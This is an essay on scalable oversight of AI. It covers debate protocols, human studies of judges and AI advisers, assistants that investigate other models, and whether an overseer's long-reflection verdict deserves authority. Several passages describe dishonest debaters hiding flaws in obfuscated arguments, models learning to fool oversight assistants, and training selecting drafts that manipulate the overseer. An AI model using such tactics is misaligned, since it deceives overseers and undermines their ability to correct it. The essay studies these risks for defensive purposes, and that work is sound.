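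Still, this is the strongest form of the substitution premise. If two AI systems compete to persuade them, people can verify with a fixed amount of judgment anything they could verify by reflecting at enormous length. But the long reflection has to consist of steps that people can judge one at a time, so Wentworth's doubt about whether problems split up in this way applies here too. The debaters must also predict human judgment very accurately. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a debate that depends on such a step will give the wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work despite such errors.

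Later work addresses the judge's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a person do the checking, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can steer a judge by framing entirely true evidence. In the contract debate, the drafter might correctly say that the supplier has never refused to pay for spoiled stock, which might lead the owner to give less weight to the clause on page forty.

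### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic won the contract debate because it knew which half of the argument contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the honest side often didn't know this when people debated physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats or how a ball moves on a string. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error.

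The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime. The honest debater cites a reliable test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and it has none above *X*. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which is too hard for either debater. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other says probably contains an error.

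Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would make debate fail, because the honest side might persuade the judge that errors in the proof would be easier to find. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, a debater picks a claim that supports the wrong answer but has about a 50% chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats the process. He doesn't know which of his claims are false, so questioning him won't reveal them. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them already had around 30 claims with less than half the argument spelled out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

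Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for flaws, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If a single bad step ruins the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding that step. If the conclusion fails only when 200 steps are bad, the judge will almost certainly find at least one.

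The 2023 protocol avoids the problem because the drafter writes out every step in a form people can judge, and the critic can check them all. This is a big demand because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version people could judge may be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim down further. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check.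 If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover challenges is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. Because the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't gain from knowing that the flaw exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average gains in this way without using vastly more computation.

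An honest prover can still win, under two assumptions. It has to know the right answer to every claim it makes, and its argument has to be stable. If each claim is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*, stability requires that

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho \cdot \varepsilon$$

for a fairly small number *ρ*. Suppose a drug works according to two thirds of the studies on it, and the conclusion is that most studies favour the drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof with *q* essential steps, one error anywhere is enough, so *ρ* is *q*. The protocol saves a lot of work only when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*. The owner's contract is more like the proof, since a single bad clause can undo the protection he gets from the others.

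When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true conclusions as well as false ones, which the researchers call erring on the side of safety. The estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims made at a time. That is a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, which limits how much evidence the prover can offer at each stage. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability wrongly.

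Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but doubted that the protocol solved her physics examples. She had always worried that a judge can't tell some honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol handles those by rejecting both. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Nobody has established how many real questions have such arguments. Another reader asked what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable, since the prover writes the claims and could exploit this. The reply conceded that systematic bias in the human judges was a big issue.

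### Chatting with an unreliable model

The first experiments with people used a much simpler setup than debate. Bowman and colleagues let non-experts talk to a language model with 52 billion parameters and then answer four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, which asks about a story, and the five-minute limit was too short to read it. Each task had only five participants, with 100 questions to answer with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The team excluded one participant from each task because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model.

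| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either the model or the same people did alone. They asked it for facts before asking for an answer, or tested each option as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. But they saw the right answer after every question, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not. They also sometimes accepted false claims with great confidence. On the MMLU questions where the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

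A less impressive strategy might explain much of the MMLU result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on MMLU questions when they went beyond one exchange with the model. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation supports this. If we allow for lucky guesses, people alone knew about 43% of the MMLU answers. If they gave those and accepted the model's answer on the rest, with the model right 57% of the time, they would score

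$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.76$$

They scored almost exactly that, although the calculation assumes that people and the model found different questions hard. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%. The actual result was almost five points higher, perhaps because people could check the model's claims against the story. Deferring in this way works only while people know things the model doesn't.

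### Two advisers or one

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on difficult QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Only the debaters had read the story. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge chose when to stop, and lost a little of their score for every extra round. Another round was worth this penalty if it would raise the judge's probability for the right answer from, say, 80% to about 83%.

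The team compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. Better debaters should therefore help the judge in a debate, whereas better advisers should make consultancy worse. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the team found no difference between the two methods.

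In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a newer GPT-4 write 16 arguments for each turn and submit the one a judge would find most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive arguments made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This matters because training tends to make models more persuasive whether or not they are right.

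These two experiments come closest to a direct test of the substitution premise. Judges read around 1,000 words of argument instead of a story of about 5,000 words. With AI debaters, they were nearly as accurate as unhurried readers, who had scored 89% on questions of this kind, though with four options instead of two. But the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, and the debaters could show them passages that the judges knew were genuine. A non-lawyer judging a legal argument also lacks the training to tell what a passage means.

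### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a setup closer to ordinary chatbot use, in which the model chooses which answer to support and is usually right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to a GPT-3.5 model and answered again, which took about seven minutes per question. The model had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

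Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% if they had copied the model's answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the team had not planned that comparison.

The second study gave people far more time. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks and did about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

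Doing the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken each claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. Ten others did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen one. With a group this small, that may be luck, but it suggests that an overseer who wants to use long deliberation to check a model should start before reading the model's answer.

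### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in how well a judge could do by trusting the adviser. Suppose the adviser is right with probability *m*, and the judge overrules a share *a* of its wrong answers and a share *b* of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is

$$m(1-b) + (1-m)a$$

This is higher than *m* only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

In a consultancy where the adviser is wrong half the time, the judge does better than accepting every answer by overruling wrong answers even slightly more often than right ones. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, the judge has to overrule wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones, and at 95%, more than 19 times as often. The same skill at spotting bad arguments can therefore look useful in one experiment and useless in another. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped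 human judges do better than consulting a modern frontier model that picks its own answer.

Consultancy with an adviser who is right only half the time is artificial, but Michael and colleagues chose it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to argue for falsehoods as readily as for truths. A developer worried about deception cares most about the cases where the model is wrong, and those are the cases where hearing both sides helped in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. A developer who only wants accurate labels from a good model may do best to accept its answers.

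It also matters whether the judge has reliable evidence. Marked quotations let a judge settle a dispute about a story, but the chat about Lojban contained nothing as trustworthy. Participants in the second study could check against the whole web, but they already knew the model's judgment.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied judges who start out with an opinion, comparing 448 debates with 448 consultancies about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments, but it helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

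*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and about half the participants were recruited because they held a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns, with at most 100 words a turn. Debate corrected some false beliefs, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though random guessing would have scored 50%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, and combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Having judges discuss the question with each other did not help.

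These judges did much worse than those with 84% or 88% accuracy. Each saw only one short debate, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes, and the debaters had no marked quotations to settle a point. The contract owner would be in a similar position the first time he judged a debate about the law.

A developer who needs millions of verdicts would also want AI judges, but results with them were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites an experiment on four oversight games. For the same gap in ability between overseer and AI system, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

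### Assistants that investigate other models

In a debate, AI systems argue about an answer, but an overseer may also want to know how the model behaves in general, which no single answer can show. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argued in 2026 for training specialised assistants to investigate other models and report in terms a person can act on. He thinks general-purpose chatbots won't be enough, because they will become superhuman at oversight only when AI in general becomes superhuman, which is too late.

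His case depends on many oversight tasks being hard to do but easy to check. Finding a prompt that makes a model encourage self-harm may take an enormous search, but the problem is plain to anyone who sees the prompt and the reply. A developer can therefore have a language model score each attempt and use the scores to train an assistant to search better. Transluce's assistants have searched through more than 40 million tokens for such behaviour and found models that responded angrily to users or reinforced their delusions.

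Another kind of assistant describes what makes a given neuron in a network fire. To check a description, a program uses it to predict when the neuron will fire, then compares the predictions with when it does. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to write these descriptions, wrote better ones than GPT-4. Steinhardt takes this as evidence that developers can improve oversight without waiting for AI to become more capable in general.

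AI assistance could save overseers a great deal of time. One set of records of AI agents at work can contain 400 million tokens, which would take a person about ten working years to read. Transluce's tool Docent reads the records and helps the user turn a vague worry, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tasks, into a precise question with evidence for the answer. Steinhardt would judge such an assistant by whether its users can correctly answer questions about the system they are overseeing. This test is more demanding than asking whether users found the assistant helpful, and the freelancers' list of research questions would probably have failed it.

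A commenter objected that Steinhardt seemed to assume the AI systems involved were not working against their overseers. If a developer trains a model against an assistant's findings, the model may learn to fool the assistant, even one that is superhuman at grading. Using the assistant only for audits would give the model less to learn from, but would also make the assistant less useful. It is also unclear why anyone should trust the assistant. Steinhardt replied that an assistant can be much smaller than the models it investigates, so it is less likely to have strange properties of its own. He hoped a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch the investigated model.

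The two replies are in tension, because a smaller assistant may be easier for a large model to fool. The neuron example shows that a small model can beat a larger one at a narrow task, but that task doesn't involve deliberate concealment. The commenter also asked about cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, where checking a finding is hard too. Steinhardt hoped that such cases would break down into simpler ideas that people or assistants could verify separately.

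An assistant could also mislead people just by leaving something out. To address this, Steinhardt proposes comparing reports in pairs. If one report omits something important, the assistant writing the other could point this out, and a person who saw both would prefer the second. This is a small debate, and it works only if the other assistant notices the omission.

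## Whether the verdict after long thought should be trusted

Predicted judgments, trees of short thinkers and debates are all attempts to get the verdict an overseer would reach after long thought, without requiring the long thought. Suppose that thought took no time or money, so a developer could have the verdict on every contract an AI system drafts. The authority premise is that this would be the right verdict to train on. The premise is easier to accept for whether a court would enforce the supplier's liability cap than for how much risk the warehouse owner should take, because a year of study might change the owner as well as inform him.

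### A thinker who comes back changed

In 2014, Christiano raised this worry about his own proposal, approval-directed agents, which act on a prediction of the overseer's considered rating. He wrote that an overseer who thinks for a very long time might end up with different priorities. The overseer might care less about the real world, or become convinced of living in a simulation. If an AI system worked out the verdict by simulating the overseer, the simulated overseer would be right about this, and might start rating contracts by their effect on the simulation instead of the warehouse.

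That was one reason Christiano preferred to start with a few hours of ordinary thought. He expected developers to move gradually to more powerful overseers, because small changes are easier to predict and increasingly capable assistants can help with each one.

Suppose a developer starts with a four-hour verdict and doubles the thinking time at each step. Nine doublings reach a working year, and 23 reach more than 10,000 working years. If each step has a 2% chance of letting in a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of getting through unharmed is

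$$0.98^{9} \approx 0.83 \quad \text{for a year}, \qquad 0.98^{23} \approx 0.63 \quad \text{for 10,000 years}$$

The 2% figure is invented, and good assistants might make it much smaller. But small steps have another weakness, because each overseer checks only the next one. The four-hour owner may trust the eight-hour owner, who trusts the sixteen-hour owner, and so on, even if the four-hour owner would be appalled by the last one.

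Christiano did not mind overseers changing. He wanted them to become wiser while keeping the same values, which works only if an overseer can tell greater wisdom from a change of values. One commenter imagined a manipulator who talks Hugh, the overseer, into handing over the job. Christiano had noted that if a botched attempt to specify Hugh put the wrong overseer in place, that overseer would have reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, so Hugh might never discover the mistake. He thought this unlikely, because such an attempt would probably produce nothing intelligent enough to scheme.

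A developer could also give the overseer a smaller task. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano contrasts rating an action with settling what kind of society people want, which might require them to become radically different and wiser. He argues that to rate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". In his example, a system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People might work out which box it is if they reflected for long enough, but their knowledge is no use to the system if it can't work out the answer itself. The owner could therefore stop studying once he knows what the AI system knows about the contract. This keeps the deliberation short while the system knows only a little more than he does. If it has absorbed more law than anyone could read in a lifetime,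 he would still need several lifetimes of study.

In a later discussion, a commenter pointed out that a developer still has to specify what "considered it at length" means, or get the AI system to learn it. The developer also needs a model of the person who begins the reflection. Another commenter replied that the system could learn from examples of ratings people gave after reflecting, and that a poor predictor would make the system less useful without making it act against anyone. That seems right if the predictor's errors are small and random. But someone has to run the sessions that produce the examples, and whoever chooses the reading list and the teachers decides what "at length" means in practice. An owner who spent a year with litigators would probably worry about different clauses than one who spent it with mediators.

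### The adviser who knows everything

Philosophers have long argued about whether a better-informed version of a person has any authority over the actual one. A 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, introduces the idea with a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, when it actually contains bleach. What is good for him seems to depend on what he would want if he knew the facts, and Henry Sidgwick considered a view of this kind in 1874. However, a man who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of him wouldn't want to, because he would already know them.

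Peter Railton dealt with this in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. Michael Smith later defended a related account of reasons for action. Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. The owner after a year of law is a less idealized adviser of this kind to the owner who stayed in the warehouse, so objections to these theories may also apply to the authority premise.

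Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises an argument that Sobel and Rosati share, which goes roughly like this:

1. A fully informed adviser must know what each life open to the person would be like.
2. To know this, the adviser must experience events as someone living that life would.
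3. To say which life is best, the adviser must compare these experiences, and so must occupy all the points of view at once.
4. Some points of view exclude one another.
5. Therefore nobody could be a fully informed adviser.

Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains them by contrasting a choice between ice cream flavors with a choice between lives. Someone who chooses licorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards, so the two flavors are easy to compare. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer either.

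The adviser might instead live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would work, because suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it and the process might drive the adviser mad. He also worried that an adviser used to its superior state might decide its ordinary counterpart was better off dead, much as people might misjudge their own lives after a severe brain injury.

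Norlin replies by dropping the requirement of full information. If the adviser needs to know only what the person is capable of knowing, it doesn't have to occupy incompatible points of view. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. This reply also protects the considered judgment of an overseer, who has a year and a law library and doesn't claim to know what every possible life is like.

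But if the information is limited, the choice of limit matters. The owner's views after five hours, a month and a year may all differ, and the theory doesn't specify which of them counts. Sobel made a similar objection to the original theories, since even a fully informed person's outlook changes over time. The LessWrong post borrows Nick Bostrom's remedy of simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. According to the post, this may fail as a definition of what is good for someone. It could still help an AI system find out, with reasonable accuracy, what the person values. Similarly, a developer needs a verdict for training that is better than the alternatives, even if it doesn't define the owner's good.

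### Advice from a changed man

Rosati's other argument applies even if the adviser doesn't know everything. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and study may leave the adviser caring about different things. Norlin's example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. But if she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move a person who hates it.

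After a year of studying contract law, the owner might enjoy a well-drafted clause for its own sake and think it worth a month of arguing with the supplier, whereas if he had stayed in the warehouse he would want the software running by spring. Railton's version of the theory seems to help, because a developer can ask the owner who studied law which contract he would want for the man going back to the warehouse, instead of which one he likes.

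Shemmer objects that the student then needs some standard for turning his own wishes into advice for somebody else. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his former self, nobody would conclude that hard work was good for his former self. Telling the student to be benevolent doesn't solve the problem, because being benevolent means promoting the other person's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. This circularity is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants a definition, but less serious for a developer, who can ask the student to care about the warehouse owner's interests and rely on him to know roughly what that means.

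Shemmer also describes an informed self who converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but does not require it. The convert may sincerely want his actual self to convert too, but his actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore proposes that advisers give only advice they could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. The same test could apply to an overseer's verdicts. "The cap is zero on the first day" passes easily, since the owner would have accepted it before he read any law, but "I have come to find arbitration fascinating" fails.

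The test may be too strict where people want to change. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. Someone who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason to listen to a kinder adviser, even if she is not yet moved by the same things as the adviser.

Two other criticisms are harder to answer by adjusting the adviser. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The owner's caution, for instance, may come from having only one warehouse and one working life, and an adviser with centuries to think might no longer understand it. Loeb (1995) would abandon the approach, arguing that its causal method can't capture the intuition that informed desires are better ones. A year of study might cause the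 owner to want something without giving him a good reason to want it.

### Puppies or mirrors

Carlsmith, who also wrote about how people can check alignment research, had long treated a theory of this kind as his best guess about ethics. In a 2021 essay, he explained why he had come to doubt that it could tell anyone what to value. He imagined galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something he can't explain to a human. Carlsmith can create either that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

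If Carlsmith went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, his improved self, he would agree with galaxy Joe. That agreement wouldn't show that the process was an improvement, because a brainwashed man also agrees with whoever brainwashed him. The theory therefore needs a way to tell which processes count as improvements, and Carlsmith found no good one. Giving the person all the facts isn't enough, because facts don't settle what to want, and people who learn them in a different order may end up with different values. Using whatever process the person now favours lets a dogmatic man keep his present errors. Using the process his improved self would favour is circular, since nearly any process can produce someone who endorses it.

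The way an overseer reflects matters much less if different kinds of reflection lead to the same conclusions, and Carlsmith allowed that they might. He also thought partial agreement could be useful. Few of the people he might become through reflection would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagreed about other things. Similarly, a developer could train on the verdicts that an overseer would reach through almost any sensible kind of reflection, and treat the others as unsettled. Carlsmith concluded that when different kinds of reflection lead to different verdicts, a person has to choose which of his possible selves to listen to, and that no amount of information can settle that choice.

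A commenter added that people with firm convictions on a question risk more by adopting whatever they would think after long reflection than people without firm views, who have little to lose. Those with convictions could lose something they consider worth fighting for, and might accept only forms of reflection that are unlikely to change them much. Carlsmith replied that such caution might be reasonable for almost anyone.

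### Eighty hours of argument

Galaxy Joe is hypothetical, but researchers can check whether careful people's views converge when they think about the same question for weeks. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suspected that the two groups had barely engaged with each other.

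The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, designed a smaller and more intensive follow-up for April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. For eight weeks they debated online and made forecasts. They also had one-to-one video calls with members of the other group, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The main question was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, reported these medians:

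| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

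The discussion explains only part of the concerned group's five-point drop. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

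Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their views through the first tournament, so a random group might have changed its views more. Eighty hours is also only two weeks of work, far short of a year. A forecast for 2100 offers none of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for trustworthy intuition. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. In their tournament,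 the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

Shared experiments may do more than discussion to change beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had done research with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but some learned when their own prediction held and when their opponent's did.

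A developer training an AI system to judge whether a new model was safe to release would face the same split. A system that learned from the concerned group's considered judgments would give an estimate of the risk about 170 times as high as one that learned from the sceptics'. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, which is far from what either group typically believed. More time might eventually bring the groups together, but if it didn't, the developer would still have to choose between them.

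### When neither side is mistaken

The forecasters disagreed about something that will either happen or not. Some disagreements may have no right answer, as a commenter argued in the 2021 discussion of Cotra's post. Suppose the crowdworkers in a sandwiching experiment mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support abortion rights. The experiment would succeed if the crowdworkers' feedback produced a model that gave the experts' answers. Then suppose the researchers apply the same procedure to the experts, and the resulting model favours legalising infanticide. The commenter asked whether the experts could object or would have to accept the model's view as better judgment. In his view, people can disagree about values without either side being mistaken or defective, so sandwiching is the wrong way to approach moral questions.

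The same difficulty arises when one person thinks for a long time. If an opponent of abortion comes to support it after a year of study, he may have learned something, or he may have absorbed the opinions of his teachers. An experiment that scores him by his agreement with the experts would count both as progress.

Wentworth thought that moral disagreement between people was not a particularly important problem for AI safety, because whether advanced AI is a disaster depends mostly on values that people share so completely that they never discuss them. His examples of failure included an AI system that floods a room to fill a cauldron, and one that gives its user a heart attack so that he might fall onto the button for positive feedback. He wrote that an AI system held up by questions like how much to give to charity would mean people had already "mostly-won". He thought that even aligning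 it with one person picked at random would probably go reasonably well.

The commenter accepted that such a system would be a good sign, but said that developers couldn't get most of the way to safety by training a language model to discuss morality. Wentworth agreed. A model could discuss charity sensibly and still design a fusion power plant that was easy to turn into a bomb, because nobody had thought to say they didn't want that.

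If Wentworth is right, long deliberation matters most for discovering what a plan would do. An overseer might need a year to find the heart attack in the plan, but not to decide that it is bad. The authority premise is fairly safe in such cases, because the overseer learns more about the consequences without changing his values. Wentworth's answer covers catastrophes, but developers also train models to discuss abortion, grief and politics with very large numbers of people. When a developer's experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about suicide, the developer has to choose between them or train the model to tell users that experts differ. Thinking for longer may not show which expert is right.

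### One draft in a hundred thousand

Training favours whatever wins the overseer's approval, so it selects drafts for their influence on him, unlike the drafts discussed so far. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and an exact scan of Hugh, the overseer in the essay. The developer describes every possible course of action to a simulated Hugh and takes the one he approves of most. The chosen action would be one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it.

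Suppose a share *p* of all possible drafts would persuade the owner to accept bad terms, and he would rate these drafts above every honest one. If an AI system picks the highest-rated of *n* random drafts, the chance that it picks a harmful one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, a single draft is almost certainly harmless. With 1,000 drafts the chance of a harmful winner is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. Suppose longer thought makes the owner a hundred times harder to fool, so that *p* falls to one in a million. The risk with 100,000 drafts then drops to about 10%, but with ten million it is again over 99.99%. Longer deliberation makes a fixed amount of search safer, but a developer can cancel the gain by searching harder. Training pushes a model towards highly rated drafts in much the same way, though it isn't literally a search through random drafts.

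More time could also raise *p*. A memo of forty true but one-sided points might persuade an owner who has an afternoon to read it, but not one who has three minutes and won't get past the first page. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers' own research similarly made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Conversations with AI can also change firmly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which a conversation tailored to the believer's own evidence substantially and durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Many researchers had assumed that evidence could hardly shift such beliefs. The AI was arguing for the truth, and the facts may explain most of the effect, so the result doesn't show that a model could argue people into a falsehood as easily. But it suggests that a long exchange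 with an AI system can have lasting effects on an overseer's beliefs.

Being able to tell persuasion from insight would help. Carlsmith discussed testing whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. A developer could try this by having the AI system argue for the contract to one overseer and against it to another. If both are convinced, their verdicts are weak evidence about the contract. Carlsmith thought the test was too narrow, since some ideas may take hold because of their content. He imagined a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists, who then say it opened their eyes. The test also counts against some attachments that most people consider healthy, such as fondness for a home town, since a person would have grown just as fond of a different one.

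Christiano responded to the brainwashing example by saying that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, which iterated amplification is meant to ensure. He conceded that even a stupid process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough. He also suggested that Hugh approve the steps in an AI system's reasoning as well as its final proposals. A system that chose each step because Hugh approved of it wouldn't search for actions he misjudges, although a commenter thought this would only shift his errors to the reasoning steps.

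Another commenter read the proposal as requiring the overseer to be only slightly smarter than the system at each stage, provided he can see all the information the system has. More time can give the overseer some of that advantage. An owner who studies the law independently for a year will be better at spotting a bad clause, whoever drafted it. But if the AI system is a better lawyer than he will ever be and also chooses what he reads, he could spend the whole year reading material that supports its position.
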